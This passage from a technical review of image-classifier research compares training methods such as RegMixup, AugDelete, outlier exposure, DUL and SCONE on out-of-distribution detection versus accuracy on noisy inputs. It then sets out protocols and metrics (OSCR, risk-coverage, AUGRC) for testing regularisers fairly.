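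RegMixup beats the standard network in every row of the table above, but later tests gave mixed results. Xiong and colleagues, using the maximum logit score, found gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup matched the standard network (86.97% against 87.00%) only with heavy blends, and fell to about 81.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$. In OpenOOD's near-OOD results with MSP as the detector, RegMixup gains a point on ImageNet-1K (77.04% against 76.02%) but loses half a point on CIFAR-10 (87.47% against 88.03%). RegMixup seems to remove most of mixup's harm, but whether it improves on standard training depends on the dataset and the detector.

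### Retraining only the last layer: AugDelete

KNN uses the features and hardly suffers from softer labels, whereas the maximum logit score uses the output of the last layer and suffers a great deal. Xiong and colleagues concluded that most of the damage sits in the last layer and that one could repair it there. Their method, AugDelete, works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the finished network once and store their features.
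2. Keep every other layer fixed and retrain the last layer on the stored features for 15 epochs, using ordinary labels and no mixup.

On the ResNet-50 trained with the new TorchVision recipe, this method raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 72.84% to 83.08%, about the old recipe's level, while accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%. A tenth of the training images was enough for a significant improvement, and 20% to 30% gave the full effect. The method also helped transformers, raising a ViT-B/16's near-OOD AUROC from 68.30% to 79.83%.

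The repair is incomplete, since FPR95 remained at 63.11%, compared with 53.02% for the old recipe. NNGuide, which combines the energy score with feature similarity, rose from 65.77% to 77.54% but had scored 86.68% on the old network. KNN did not change because it ignores the last layer. On ImageNet-200, the network trained with label smoothing gained less than a point and stayed about 2 points below the standard network.

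Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to features that the softer labels have already altered. The gap doesn't remain on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with label smoothing and with mixup reached an average AUROC of about 91% after AugDelete, against 89.3% for the standard network without it. Retraining every layer of the ResNet-50 without augmentation improved detection little more than AugDelete did, and it lowered accuracy slightly more.

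The AugDelete paper reports accuracy only on clean images. Because AugDelete keeps the features, it may also keep mixup's gain on corrupted images, but its new last layer never trains on blended images, and the paper doesn't test whether the gain remains.

### Changing the recipe: AugRevise

AugRevise removes the problem during training. It drops label smoothing, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, and adds a third term to the RegMixup loss. Xiong and colleagues found that heavily blended images score much like OOD images, so they use blended images as stand-ins for OOD ones. The added term trains the network to give a clean image a higher energy score than a blended one, with a larger gap for heavier blends.

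The AugRevise paper describes the target as a ratio between the largest logits, but its formula fixes the ratio between the sums $\sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is equivalent to fixing the gap between energy scores. For a half-and-half blend the ratio is 2, so the clean image should score $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the blend. AugRevise finishes with AugDelete because the last layer has still been trained on blended labels.

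The table compares the ResNet-50 versions on ImageNet-1K, using the maximum logit score.

| Training | Epochs | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 90 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 53.0 |
| New recipe | 600 | 80.9 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| New recipe + AugDelete | 600 + 15 (last layer only) | 80.3 | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| AugRevise from scratch | 100 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 49.1 |
| New recipe + AugRevise | 600 + 10 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 54.0 |

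Training from scratch with AugRevise gives the best detection scores, but accuracy is 3 points lower than with the new recipe, partly because training is a sixth as long. Training the new recipe's finished network for ten more epochs with AugRevise keeps most of its accuracy and nearly matches the AUROC of training from scratch. The gain over the old recipe is less than 2 points of AUROC, and it shrinks to half a point with NNGuide. On ImageNet-200, adding label smoothing back to AugRevise lowered AUROC from 87.88% to 87.17% and accuracy from 87.67% to 87.33%.

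## Does training for detection reduce accuracy on noisy inputs?

Training for detection often reduces accuracy on noisy inputs. Networks trained on extra OOD images to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like usually keep their accuracy on clean images but can become much less accurate on noisy ones, by as much as 15 points on CIFAR-10. The size of the loss depends on the extra images and the training objective, and some methods avoid it.

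### Outlier exposure

Most of these methods build on outlier exposure, which Lee and Cheon used to train their teacher networks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it. The classifier trains on labelled pictures of known classes together with unlabelled pictures from elsewhere, called outliers, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[H(u, p(x'))\bigr], \qquad H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

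The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest, at $\log K$, when the network gives every class the same probability. If a tapir outlier gets logits of 9, 4 and 1 for dog, cat and horse, the second term is about 4.34. Equal logits would reduce it to 1.10.

For their CIFAR networks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich drew the outliers from a large web collection with the CIFAR images removed. Ten epochs of extra training with $\lambda = 0.5$ raised MSP's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. They chose $\lambda$ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible, but that check did not cover noisy images.

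They also tried an easy way to make outliers, which was to add noise to pictures of known classes. The network soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar pictures. Such training would also directly teach a network to have low confidence in its classification of a grainy picture of a dog.

### The cost under mild noise

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind OpenOOD, measured how detection training affects accuracy on noisy images in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a shrunken copy of ImageNet-1K as the outliers, and tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with mild Gaussian noise. They averaged AUROC over six OOD sets, using clean images as the ID data.

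| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MSP | 96.11 | 87.35 | 89.28 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 98.72 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.10 | 79.03 | 98.39 |
| POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 98.99 |
| DPN | 95.69 | 85.52 | 98.53 |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give known pictures a higher energy score than outliers. POEM picks out the outliers that most resemble known pictures, and DPN predicts a distribution over class probabilities. Like outlier exposure, all three raise AUROC by about 9 points but reduce accuracy on noisy inputs. Most of this loss doesn't appear on clean inputs. For example, outlier exposure lowers clean accuracy by 0.07 points and noisy accuracy by almost 15.

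Outlier exposure raised the average error over the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C from 23.64% to 32.42%, but the effect varied by type. On glass blur the error almost doubled, from 42.35% to 81.99%, while on reduced contrast it fell slightly.

It also grows with the weight on the outliers, as a separate series of outlier-exposure runs showed:

| $\lambda$ | Noisy error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 |
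| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 |
| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 |

A weight of 0.0005 already delivers most of the gain in detection, for 4 points of noisy error. Raising the weight another thousandfold costs 5 more points of error and improves FPR95 by less than 3. The usual setting of 0.5 is therefore a poor choice for anyone who cares about noise. (Errors at that setting were much higher in the main comparison, at 27.43%, but accuracy there varied by about 4 points from run to run.)

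### Which outliers do the harm

ImageNet-1K is an awkward source of outliers for CIFAR-10 because its 1,000 classes include cats, ships, trucks and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Outlier exposure therefore trains the network to be unsure about real dogs when they come from a different collection, which is close to the opposite of robustness training. OpenOOD's set of 597 ImageNet classes leaves out those related to CIFAR. Using that set reduced the accuracy loss on noisy inputs from outlier exposure from about 15 points to 7. Of the six detection-trained methods that Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared, five kept more accuracy on noisy inputs with the cleaner set, and DPN kept less. The two sets also differ in size, so overlap may not fully explain these differences.

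On ImageNet-200, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on noisy inputs only slightly, from 74.84% to 74.75%. It also improved detection by only 2 points of AUROC.

In an independent test in 2025, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with and without outlier exposure, using the 597 classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and three random seeds. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look little like the outliers. They then measured accuracy on three sets of shifted images of known classes: CIFAR-10-C, the nine STL-10 classes that CIFAR-10 shares, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 points across these sets.

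Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly in this experiment, so part of the loss is unrelated to the shift. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich saw no such drop, possibly because they started from a trained classifier and fine-tuned it briefly. The choice of test sets also matters, because STL-10's images and many of CINIC-10's come from ImageNet, as do the outliers. A network could learn to be unsure about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, whatever it shows. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its images don't come from ImageNet.

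Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose deliberately between generalising to shifted pictures and detecting them.

### How uncertainty spreads from outliers to noisy pictures

Training a network to change its output on outliers also changes its output on images with similar features, because the network's output varies more or less smoothly with its features.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and cat, and let $g$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit. Assume $g$ can change by at most 1 per unit of distance in feature space. A clean dog input has $g = 6$, and outlier exposure holds $g$ at 0 on a nearby outlier.

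- A noisy dog 4 units from the clean dog and 3 from the outlier must have $g$ between 2 and 3. The network still names it correctly, with a probability between 88% and 95%.
- A noisier dog 7 units from the clean dog and 1 from the outlier must have $g$ between −1 and 1, so the label could go either way. Without the outlier, $g$ could have been as high as 13.

Heavy noise moves an image away from its clean version. If it also moves the image towards the outliers, the network's confidence drops and it then starts to make mistakes.

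Measurements on real networks partly support this account. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the entropy of predictions on shifted images of known classes before and after energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the full ImageNet outliers raised the entropy from 0.11 to 1.05, where a uniform prediction over the ten classes would give 2.30. Fine-tuning with the 597 classes raised it only to 0.14, but accuracy on noisy images still fell by almost 4 points, so some of the loss must have another cause.

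### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and support it with a theorem. It uses the total variation distance between two predictions, $TV(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they share no probability. Let $N$ be the distribution of noisy pictures of known classes and $S$ the distribution of pictures of new classes. For networks $f$ and $f'$ from some family, with predictions $p_f$ and $p_{f'}$, define

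$$d = \sup_{f, f'}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_N\,TV(p_f, p_{f'}) - \mathbb{E}_S\,TV(p_f, p_{f'})\Bigr)$$

This is the most by which two networks can disagree on the noisy pictures beyond their disagreement on the new classes. The theorem is that, for every network in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}_N\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_S\sqrt{H(u,p(x)) - \log K} - 2d$$

The left side is the classification loss on noisy pictures. The square root shrinks as the network gets better at the outlier-exposure objective, so for a fixed $d$ better detection raises the floor under the noisy loss. The proof has four steps:

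1. $H(u,p) - \log K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction. Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a small $TV(p,u)$, so a low detection loss puts predictions on new classes close to uniform.
2. By the definition of $d$ and the triangle inequality, predictions on noisy pictures are then close to uniform too, to within $d$ and a constant.
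3. The correct label puts all its probability on one class and is far from uniform, at a distance of $1 - 1/K$. A prediction near uniform is therefore far from the correct label.
4. The classification loss is at least $2\,TV(y,p) - 1$, where $y$ is the correct label, so a large distance forces a large loss.

### Does the theorem make the loss unavoidable?

If every noisy image has one correct label, and the family includes a network that gives all classes equal logits, then the constant is $C = 1 - 2/K$, or 0.8 for ten classes. This is the highest floor on the loss that the theorem can give on CIFAR-10, and it still permits perfect accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has a loss of 0.92 and makes no mistakes. The theorem limits confidence, and only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost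 along with it.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about $d$. Once $d$ reaches 0.4, the floor on the loss drops to zero, which is trivial because a loss is never negative. Suppose some network in the family gives noisy dogs a probability of 95% and gives tapirs a uniform prediction. It differs from the equal-logits network by 0.85 on the dogs and by nothing on the tapirs, so $d$ is at least 0.85 and the theorem gives only the trivial floor. The theorem is therefore informative only when no network in the family can come close to doing both tasks, which is nearly the conclusion it is meant to support.

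Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is trivial when $d$ is large, but argue that $d$ should be limited in practice because new classes are very diverse and some closely resemble known ones. However, $d$ depends on averages over all the pictures, which a few lookalikes hardly change. Large modern networks are also flexible enough to treat two sets of pictures quite differently.

*HALO* (2025), a paper on adversarial alterations, gives a small example in which one network can correctly classify every altered point from the known classes and detect every altered outlier. Two known classes and two groups of outliers occupy separate regions of a plane, far enough apart that the permitted alterations never make them overlap. Training for robust classification alone is not enough to produce such a network, which must also be trained on altered versions of both the known points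 and the outliers. Random noise is a different threat from adversarial alterations, but the same geometry applies.

The theorem does not apply directly to energy fine-tuning. Instead, the argument is that gradient descent lowers an outlier's largest logits the most, which tends to even out its logits.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), that no longer treats a prediction spread evenly across classes as the sign of an unfamiliar image. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, and the prediction is its mean, $p_k = \alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$.

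Values of 80, 10 and 10 for dog, cat and horse give the same prediction as 8, 1 and 1, which is 80% dog. The larger values describe a distribution concentrated around that prediction, and the smaller values describe a more spread-out one. The network can therefore indicate that a picture is unfamiliar by spreading the distribution out, without changing its prediction.

DUL starts from a finished classifier and trains it further with three terms:

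$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[\lambda\,\max(0,\; h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\,KL(p \,\Vert\, p_0)\Bigr]$$

Here $h$ measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, and $h_0$ is its value before the extra training. The middle term increases the spread on outliers by a margin $m$. The last term keeps the prediction $p$ on each outlier close to the original prediction, $p_0$.

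| Known classes | Noisy accuracy, standard | Noisy accuracy, DUL | AUROC, standard (MSP) | AUROC, DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.35 | 88.01 | 89.28 | 98.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.95 | 56.27 | 80.19 | 95.24 |
| ImageNet-200 | 74.84 | 75.59 | 86.98 | 89.27 |

Training for detection does not reduce accuracy on noisy inputs, though the gains are within or close to the spread between runs. Over all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the network trained for detection has an average error of 23.71%, against 23.64% for the standard network.

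Adding DUL's last term to the older methods gives a more direct test of whether the conflict belongs to detection itself or to a particular loss. These are CIFAR-10 results with the full ImageNet outliers:

| Training | Noisy accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.03 | 98.39 | 3.61 |
| Energy fine-tuning + last term | 87.45 | 98.28 | 6.17 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57 | 98.72 | 6.63 |
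| Outlier exposure + last term | 87.41 | 95.92 | 29.56 |

Energy fine-tuning recovers its accuracy on noisy inputs with little loss in detection, though clean accuracy drops by about a point. Outlier exposure also recovers its noisy accuracy, but it accepts over four times as many OOD images, because one loss term rewards a uniform prediction on outliers and the other penalizes it. This conflict comes from the uniform target, which the energy score doesn't need to separate known from new images.

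The detection figures for the CIFAR networks probably overstate how well they detect OOD inputs, because two of the six OOD sets, LSUN-R and iSUN, are very easy. OpenOOD dropped LSUN-R for its resizing artefacts. On CIFAR-10 with the full ImageNet outliers, DUL accepted no pictures from either set, but accepted 15.55% of those from Places365.

DUL's AUROC also compares pictures of new classes only with clean pictures of known classes. On CIFAR-10, the spread of the Dirichlet distribution rises steadily with noise, from −21.23 on clean pictures to −14.58 at the strongest level tested. DUL may therefore classify a noisy picture of a dog correctly and still reject it. That matters less if some noisy pictures should be rejected. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes this view, noting that a shift can remove the visual cues a clinical decision needs.

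### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

A deployed system collects many unlabelled pictures, some ordinary, some noisy and some of new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses such a mixture to improve both accuracy on noisy pictures and detection of new classes. Its method, SCONE, modifies WOODS (Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2022). WOODS trains the network to reject as much of the mixture as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the labelled pictures of known classes and still classifying those pictures well.

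WOODS works when the training mixture contains only clean pictures of known classes and pictures of new classes. When half of the mixture is noisy pictures of known classes, WOODS learns to reject those too, and its accuracy on them is 52.76%, compared with 75.05% for a standard network.

SCONE changes one number in WOODS, raising the energy score that known pictures must exceed from 0 to a margin such as 10. Raising the scores of clean dog pictures also raises those of grainy dog pictures with similar features. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks, with house numbers (SVHN) as the new class.

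| Training | Noisy accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, energy score | 75.05 | 90.96 | 35.59 |
| WOODS (margin 0) | 52.76 | 99.52 | 2.11 |
| SCONE, margin 2 | 58.47 | 99.35 | 3.19 |
| SCONE, margin 10 | 84.69 | 97.84 | 10.86 |
| SCONE, margin 20 | 84.57 | 96.29 | 19.04 |

At a margin of 10, SCONE beats the standard network on both noisy accuracy and OOD detection. It scores 32 points higher than WOODS on noisy accuracy but accepts five times as many OOD images as in-distribution. When the OOD images come from Places365, its AUROC gain over the standard network shrinks to one point.

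Bai and colleagues also prove a result for two classes. If every noisy picture lies within a distance $\delta$ of a known picture with the same label, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a margin above $\log 2 + L\delta/2$ guarantees that the network classifies every noisy picture correctly and accepts it. The classification guarantee is sound, and it is the earlier dog example in reverse, with confidence spreading outwards from the clean pictures. The acceptance guarantee is trivial, however, because the proof sets the two logits to $g/2$ and $-g/2$, and the energy score of such a pair is never below $\log 2$. A detector with its threshold at 0 would accept every picture, including tapirs, so the result does not show that accuracy on noisy pictures is compatible with detection.

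The experiments are better evidence, but SCONE has an advantage over most methods because it trains on the same type of noise and the same OOD dataset used in the test. With no noisy pictures in the mixture, SCONE's noisy accuracy was 76.52%, about the same as WOODS at 76.44%. Both were slightly above the standard network and reached an AUROC of over 99.7%, so training to reject house numbers did not hurt the recognition of noisy animals and vehicles. House numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, which fits the account based on nearby features.

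Zhang, Feng and colleagues reran SCONE on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers and no noisy training images. Its accuracy on noisy images was 78.80%, compared with 87.35% for the standard network and 80.14% for WOODS. SCONE's robustness therefore comes largely from the noisy images it trains on, and an engineer who cannot collect images with the right kind of noise is unlikely to get it. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the method to conditions that change over time, when images collected earlier may no longer resemble those arriving now.

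## How should a regulariser be tested on noise and detection together?

A fair test compares the same network trained with and without the regulariser, measuring both accuracy and detection on clean and noisy images. Many published experiments cover only part of this. The noise-injection studies measured accuracy but not detection, and the 56-network study measured detection but not accuracy under noise. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) covers more by evaluating centre loss, which pulls the features of each class together, on CIFAR-10 accuracy, OOD detection and robustness to shifted inputs.

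### The experiment, step by step

1. Fix one architecture, one training set and one training schedule. The plain network is the same recipe with the regulariser at strength zero.
2. Choose at least four strengths above zero, from one that barely changes the network to one that clearly lowers clean accuracy.
3. Train every strength, including zero, with the same three or more random seeds.
4. Set aside validation images of known classes, new classes and corruptions that do not appear in the test.
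5. Tune each detector separately for every trained network, using only the validation images.
6. Choose one strength by a rule written down in advance, such as the highest noisy accuracy among strengths that cost at most one point of near-OOD AUROC on the validation images.
7. Corrupt the test images of known and new classes with the same code, run the test once, and publish the results for every strength.

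Three seeds may be too few. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of about $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, $s$ is 0.25 points, so three seeds give a standard error of 0.2 points. But *Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports a spread of 7.85 points of AUROC for one variant of its training method on CIFAR-100. With that much variation, three seeds give a standard error of 6.4 points, and even a ten-point change could be due to chance.

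Resampling the test images shows how much a result depends on the choice of images, but extra training runs are still needed to show how much it depends on the random start. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) did both in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, drawing 500 resamples of each test set to check their ranking of detectors and averaging over several training runs, usually five. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, which matters here because a full test produces hundreds of numbers and some will change by chance.

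### Keeping the training noise out of the test

OpenOOD requires that the OOD images used in training share no classes with the OOD test images. Testing a regulariser that adds noise needs a similar rule to keep the corruptions used in training separate from those used in the test. If a network trains on Gaussian noise, its accuracy on Gaussian noise partly reflects that training. SCONE's advantage, for example, disappeared without the right noisy images in training.

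It is better to report results separately for the type of noise used in training, other kinds of noise, and corruptions such as blur and fog. A gain only on the training noise suggests that the network has learned one noise pattern. Dropping every noise corruption from the test would remove the inputs of most interest.

The regulariser's strength also needs to be chosen on corruptions that are not in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types with ImageNet-C for this purpose: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The separation is imperfect, since speckle noise looks much like the shot noise in the test.

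### Giving the plain network the same chances

The plain network should get the same detector tuning as the regularised one. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows why, though it studies medical tables instead of images. On diabetes data, a new method seemed to improve the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.089. The gain disappeared once the researchers also chose the baseline's decision threshold on the training population.

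A regulariser is easier to test with detectors that have no settings to tune. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists the energy and Mahalanobis scores among these, while ReAct, ASH and SCALE each need a tuned cut-off.

The detector must also suit the architecture. One version of ASH multiplies features by a factor based on the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. This assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for ResNets but not for many newer networks. Guglielmo and Masana found that its ImageNet AUROC was 89.68% on a ResNet-50 but 22.68% on a ViT-B/16 transformer. A regulariser tested with that detector on a transformer would look harmful or helpful for reasons unrelated to detecting new classes.

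### What to report

The results should cover one logit-based detector, one distance-based detector and one that uses feature statistics, such as Energy, KNN and GRAM respectively. GRAM is more informative on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where it works poorly and where Zhang and colleagues found that its near-OOD AUROC varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.83 points).

| Result | Images that should score high | Images that should score low | Numbers per network |
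|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | – | – | 1 |
| Noisy accuracy | – | – | 75: 15 corruptions at 5 severities |
| Standard near-OOD detection | clean ID | clean near-OOD | 6: AUROC and FPR95 for 3 detectors |
| Standard far-OOD detection | clean ID | clean far-OOD | 6 |
| Noise on known classes only | noisy ID | clean near-OOD and far-OOD | 12 per corruption and severity |
| Noise on everything | noisy ID | noisy near-OOD and far-OOD | 12 per corruption and severity |
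| Sensitivity to noise | clean ID | noisy ID | 6 per corruption and severity |

Averages by corruption group and severity are enough for the main text, with the full grid in a supplement.

In the last row, if the detector should accept noisy images of known classes, the ideal AUROC is 50%, because the scores should not separate those images from clean ones. FPR95 in that row is the share of noisy ID images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of clean ones, so its ideal value is 95%.

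### A fixed threshold under noise

AUROC has no threshold, but a deployed system needs one and usually sets it on clean images. Suppose the scores of clean ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold that accepts 95% of them is −1.645. If noise lowers the mean by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, the share of noisy ID images accepted is

$$P(S \ge -1.645) = \Phi(1.645 - 1) = \Phi(0.645) \approx 0.74$$

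| Fall in the mean score (clean standard deviations) | Noisy ID images accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 36% |

Now suppose a regulariser raises noisy accuracy from 60% to 70% but also reduces the standard deviations of clean and noisy scores by a third each. Noise still lowers the mean score by the same absolute amount, but that is now 1.5 clean standard deviations, so the detector accepts 56% of noisy images.

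If a prediction's correctness is independent of its score, the share of noisy images both accepted and correctly classified falls from 44% (0.60 × 0.74) to 39% (0.70 × 0.56). The more accurate classifier therefore gives users fewer correct answers, and its noisy accuracy would have to reach about 80% to make up for the extra rejections.

Real detection scores are rarely independent of correctness. MSP, for example, tends to give misclassified images lower scores. Without independence, the share of images that are both accepted and correctly classified can lie anywhere between 34% and 60% before the change and between 26% and 56% after it. Researchers should therefore count these images directly instead of multiplying two averages.

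AUROC can stay the same under noise even when the detector's decisions at a fixed threshold change. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and clean images average 0 for known classes and −2 for new ones. If noise lowers every score by 1, the AUROC remains 92%. But a threshold set to accept 95% of clean known images accepts 74% of noisy ones, and the share of new images it accepts falls from 36% to 9%. Lowering the threshold by 1 would restore the original behaviour, but this requires knowing how noisy the inputs are.

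### Open-set classification rate

The share of images both accepted and correct is the basis of a measure that Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced for networks that face unknown classes. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) is a curve of two quantities. For a threshold $\lambda$, with $\hat y(x)$ as the predicted class,

$$\text{CCR}(\lambda) = \frac{|\{x \in \text{ID}: \hat y(x) = y,\; S(x) \ge \lambda\}|}{N_{ID}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = \frac{|\{x \in \text{OOD}: S(x) \ge \lambda\}|}{N_{OOD}}$$

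CCR is the correct classification rate, and FPR is the share of new-class images the detector accepts. At the lowest threshold the detector accepts every image, so CCR equals ordinary accuracy. Both rates fall as the threshold rises.

*OpenAUC* (2022) proves that the area under this curve is the probability that the classifier names a random known image correctly and the detector scores it above a random new one. This is the first term of the earlier AUROC identity:

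$$\text{area} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$$

Adding or multiplying accuracy and AUROC does not give the same information as the area. In the earlier example, four known images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, two new ones score 0.7 and 0.3, and the AUROC is 0.75. If the classifier gets one known image wrong, accuracy is 75% whichever image it is, so the sum and product do not change. But the area is 0.625 if the mistake is on the image at 0.4, and 0.5 if it is on the image at 0.9, because a system can reject the low-scoring mistake and keep most of its correct answers.

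Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, prefer OSCR to AUROC because AUROC ignores how accurately the classifier labels known images. *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup* (2020) notes that the area under the OSCR curve also rewards a detector for rejecting misclassified known images before correctly classified ones. This can change which detector looks best. In the earlier figures from *One Model, Many Behaviors*, at the original ResNet-50's accuracy, MSP has a lower AUROC than KNN and GRAM but the highest OSCR area, at 69.1% against 67.9% for KNN and 68.3% for GRAM.

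The area's main weakness for judging a regulariser is that a gain in accuracy can hide a loss in detection. If accuracy rises from 76.2% to 80.9%, MSP's AUROC on correctly classified images can fall from 90.7% to 85.5% without lowering the area. Reports of the area should therefore also include its two factors, accuracy and this AUROC.

A single area under the curve also doesn't show what happens at a particular threshold. Dhamija and colleagues compared two ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier with extra images of other classes. One adds a "background" class for them, and the other, called Objectosphere, trains the network to give them small features. The table shows CCR on CIFAR-10 when the new images are house numbers.

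| Share of house numbers accepted | CCR, background class | CCR, Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| 1% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 69.8% | 68.9% |

Which method is better depends on how many false acceptances the user can tolerate. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of label smoothing for open-set recognition, reports both the area under the curve and the CCR at an FPR of 5%.

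Performance at low false positive rates can also be impossible to measure. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that many softmax probabilities equal 1 to any reasonable precision, so no threshold separates the most confident images and the curve stops short of its left end. It concludes that the area under the curve therefore cannot be computed. Logit-based scores largely avoid these ties because they have no upper limit. Averages over classes can also mislead, so *GHOST* (2025) compares CCR for the tenth of classes that the network classifies best and the tenth it classifies worst.

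### Risk–coverage curves

Risk–coverage curves describe the system from the user's side. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of those accepted inputs that it gets wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = \frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\lambda) = \frac{N_{\text{accepted and wrong}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}}$$

In the threshold example, again assuming independence, the regulariser lowers selective risk on noisy images from 40% to 30% and coverage from 74% to 56%. More of the accepted answers are correct, but a person has to handle 44% of the images instead of 26%. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues for risk-coverage curves partly because they show this drop in coverage, which a ROC curve does not.

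The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for failure detection because it combines accuracy and ranking without hand-chosen weights. For tests with new classes, they count every accepted new-class image as a failure and remove misclassified known images, so that the result reflects the new classes.

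Traub and colleagues object that AURC depends too much on a few confident mistakes. Suppose a system ranks four images by score and gets one wrong. Moving the mistake from first place to second improves AURC by 0.25, from second to third by 0.125, and from third to fourth by 0.083. They propose dividing the accepted mistakes by all $N$ inputs, which makes each of these moves worth the same 0.0625. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, has a simple form:

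$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac12 (1-a)^2$$

$\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a correctly classified image scores higher than a misclassified one. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the better method had a few very confident failures. Many of these failures were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching to AUGRC changed which of the 13 scoring methods ranked in the top three on five of six datasets.

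AUGRC can also hide a decline in failure detection. If noisy accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while $\text{AUROC}_f$ falls from 0.85 to 0.75, AUGRC improves from 0.116 to 0.098. The system makes fewer undetected mistakes on average, so AUGRC is the right measure for a user choosing between two finished systems. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how the regulariser affected the detector.

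Unlike OSCR, risk–coverage measures also depend on the proportion of test images from new classes. Suppose a system accepts 95% of known images, all correctly classified, and 20% of new ones. Its selective risk is 17% if half the test images are new, and 0.2% if 1% are.

The choice of measure matters less for picking a detector than for judging a regulariser. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 detectors in 48 settings, and in 83% of the settings the best detector by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95. FPR95 left more detectors tied for first place, an average of 4.1 against 2.5 for AUGRC, because a single threshold gives less information.

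### Reading the results

Testing a regulariser with only one detector can be misleading, because it may help one detector and hurt another. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 results, RegMixup raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%.

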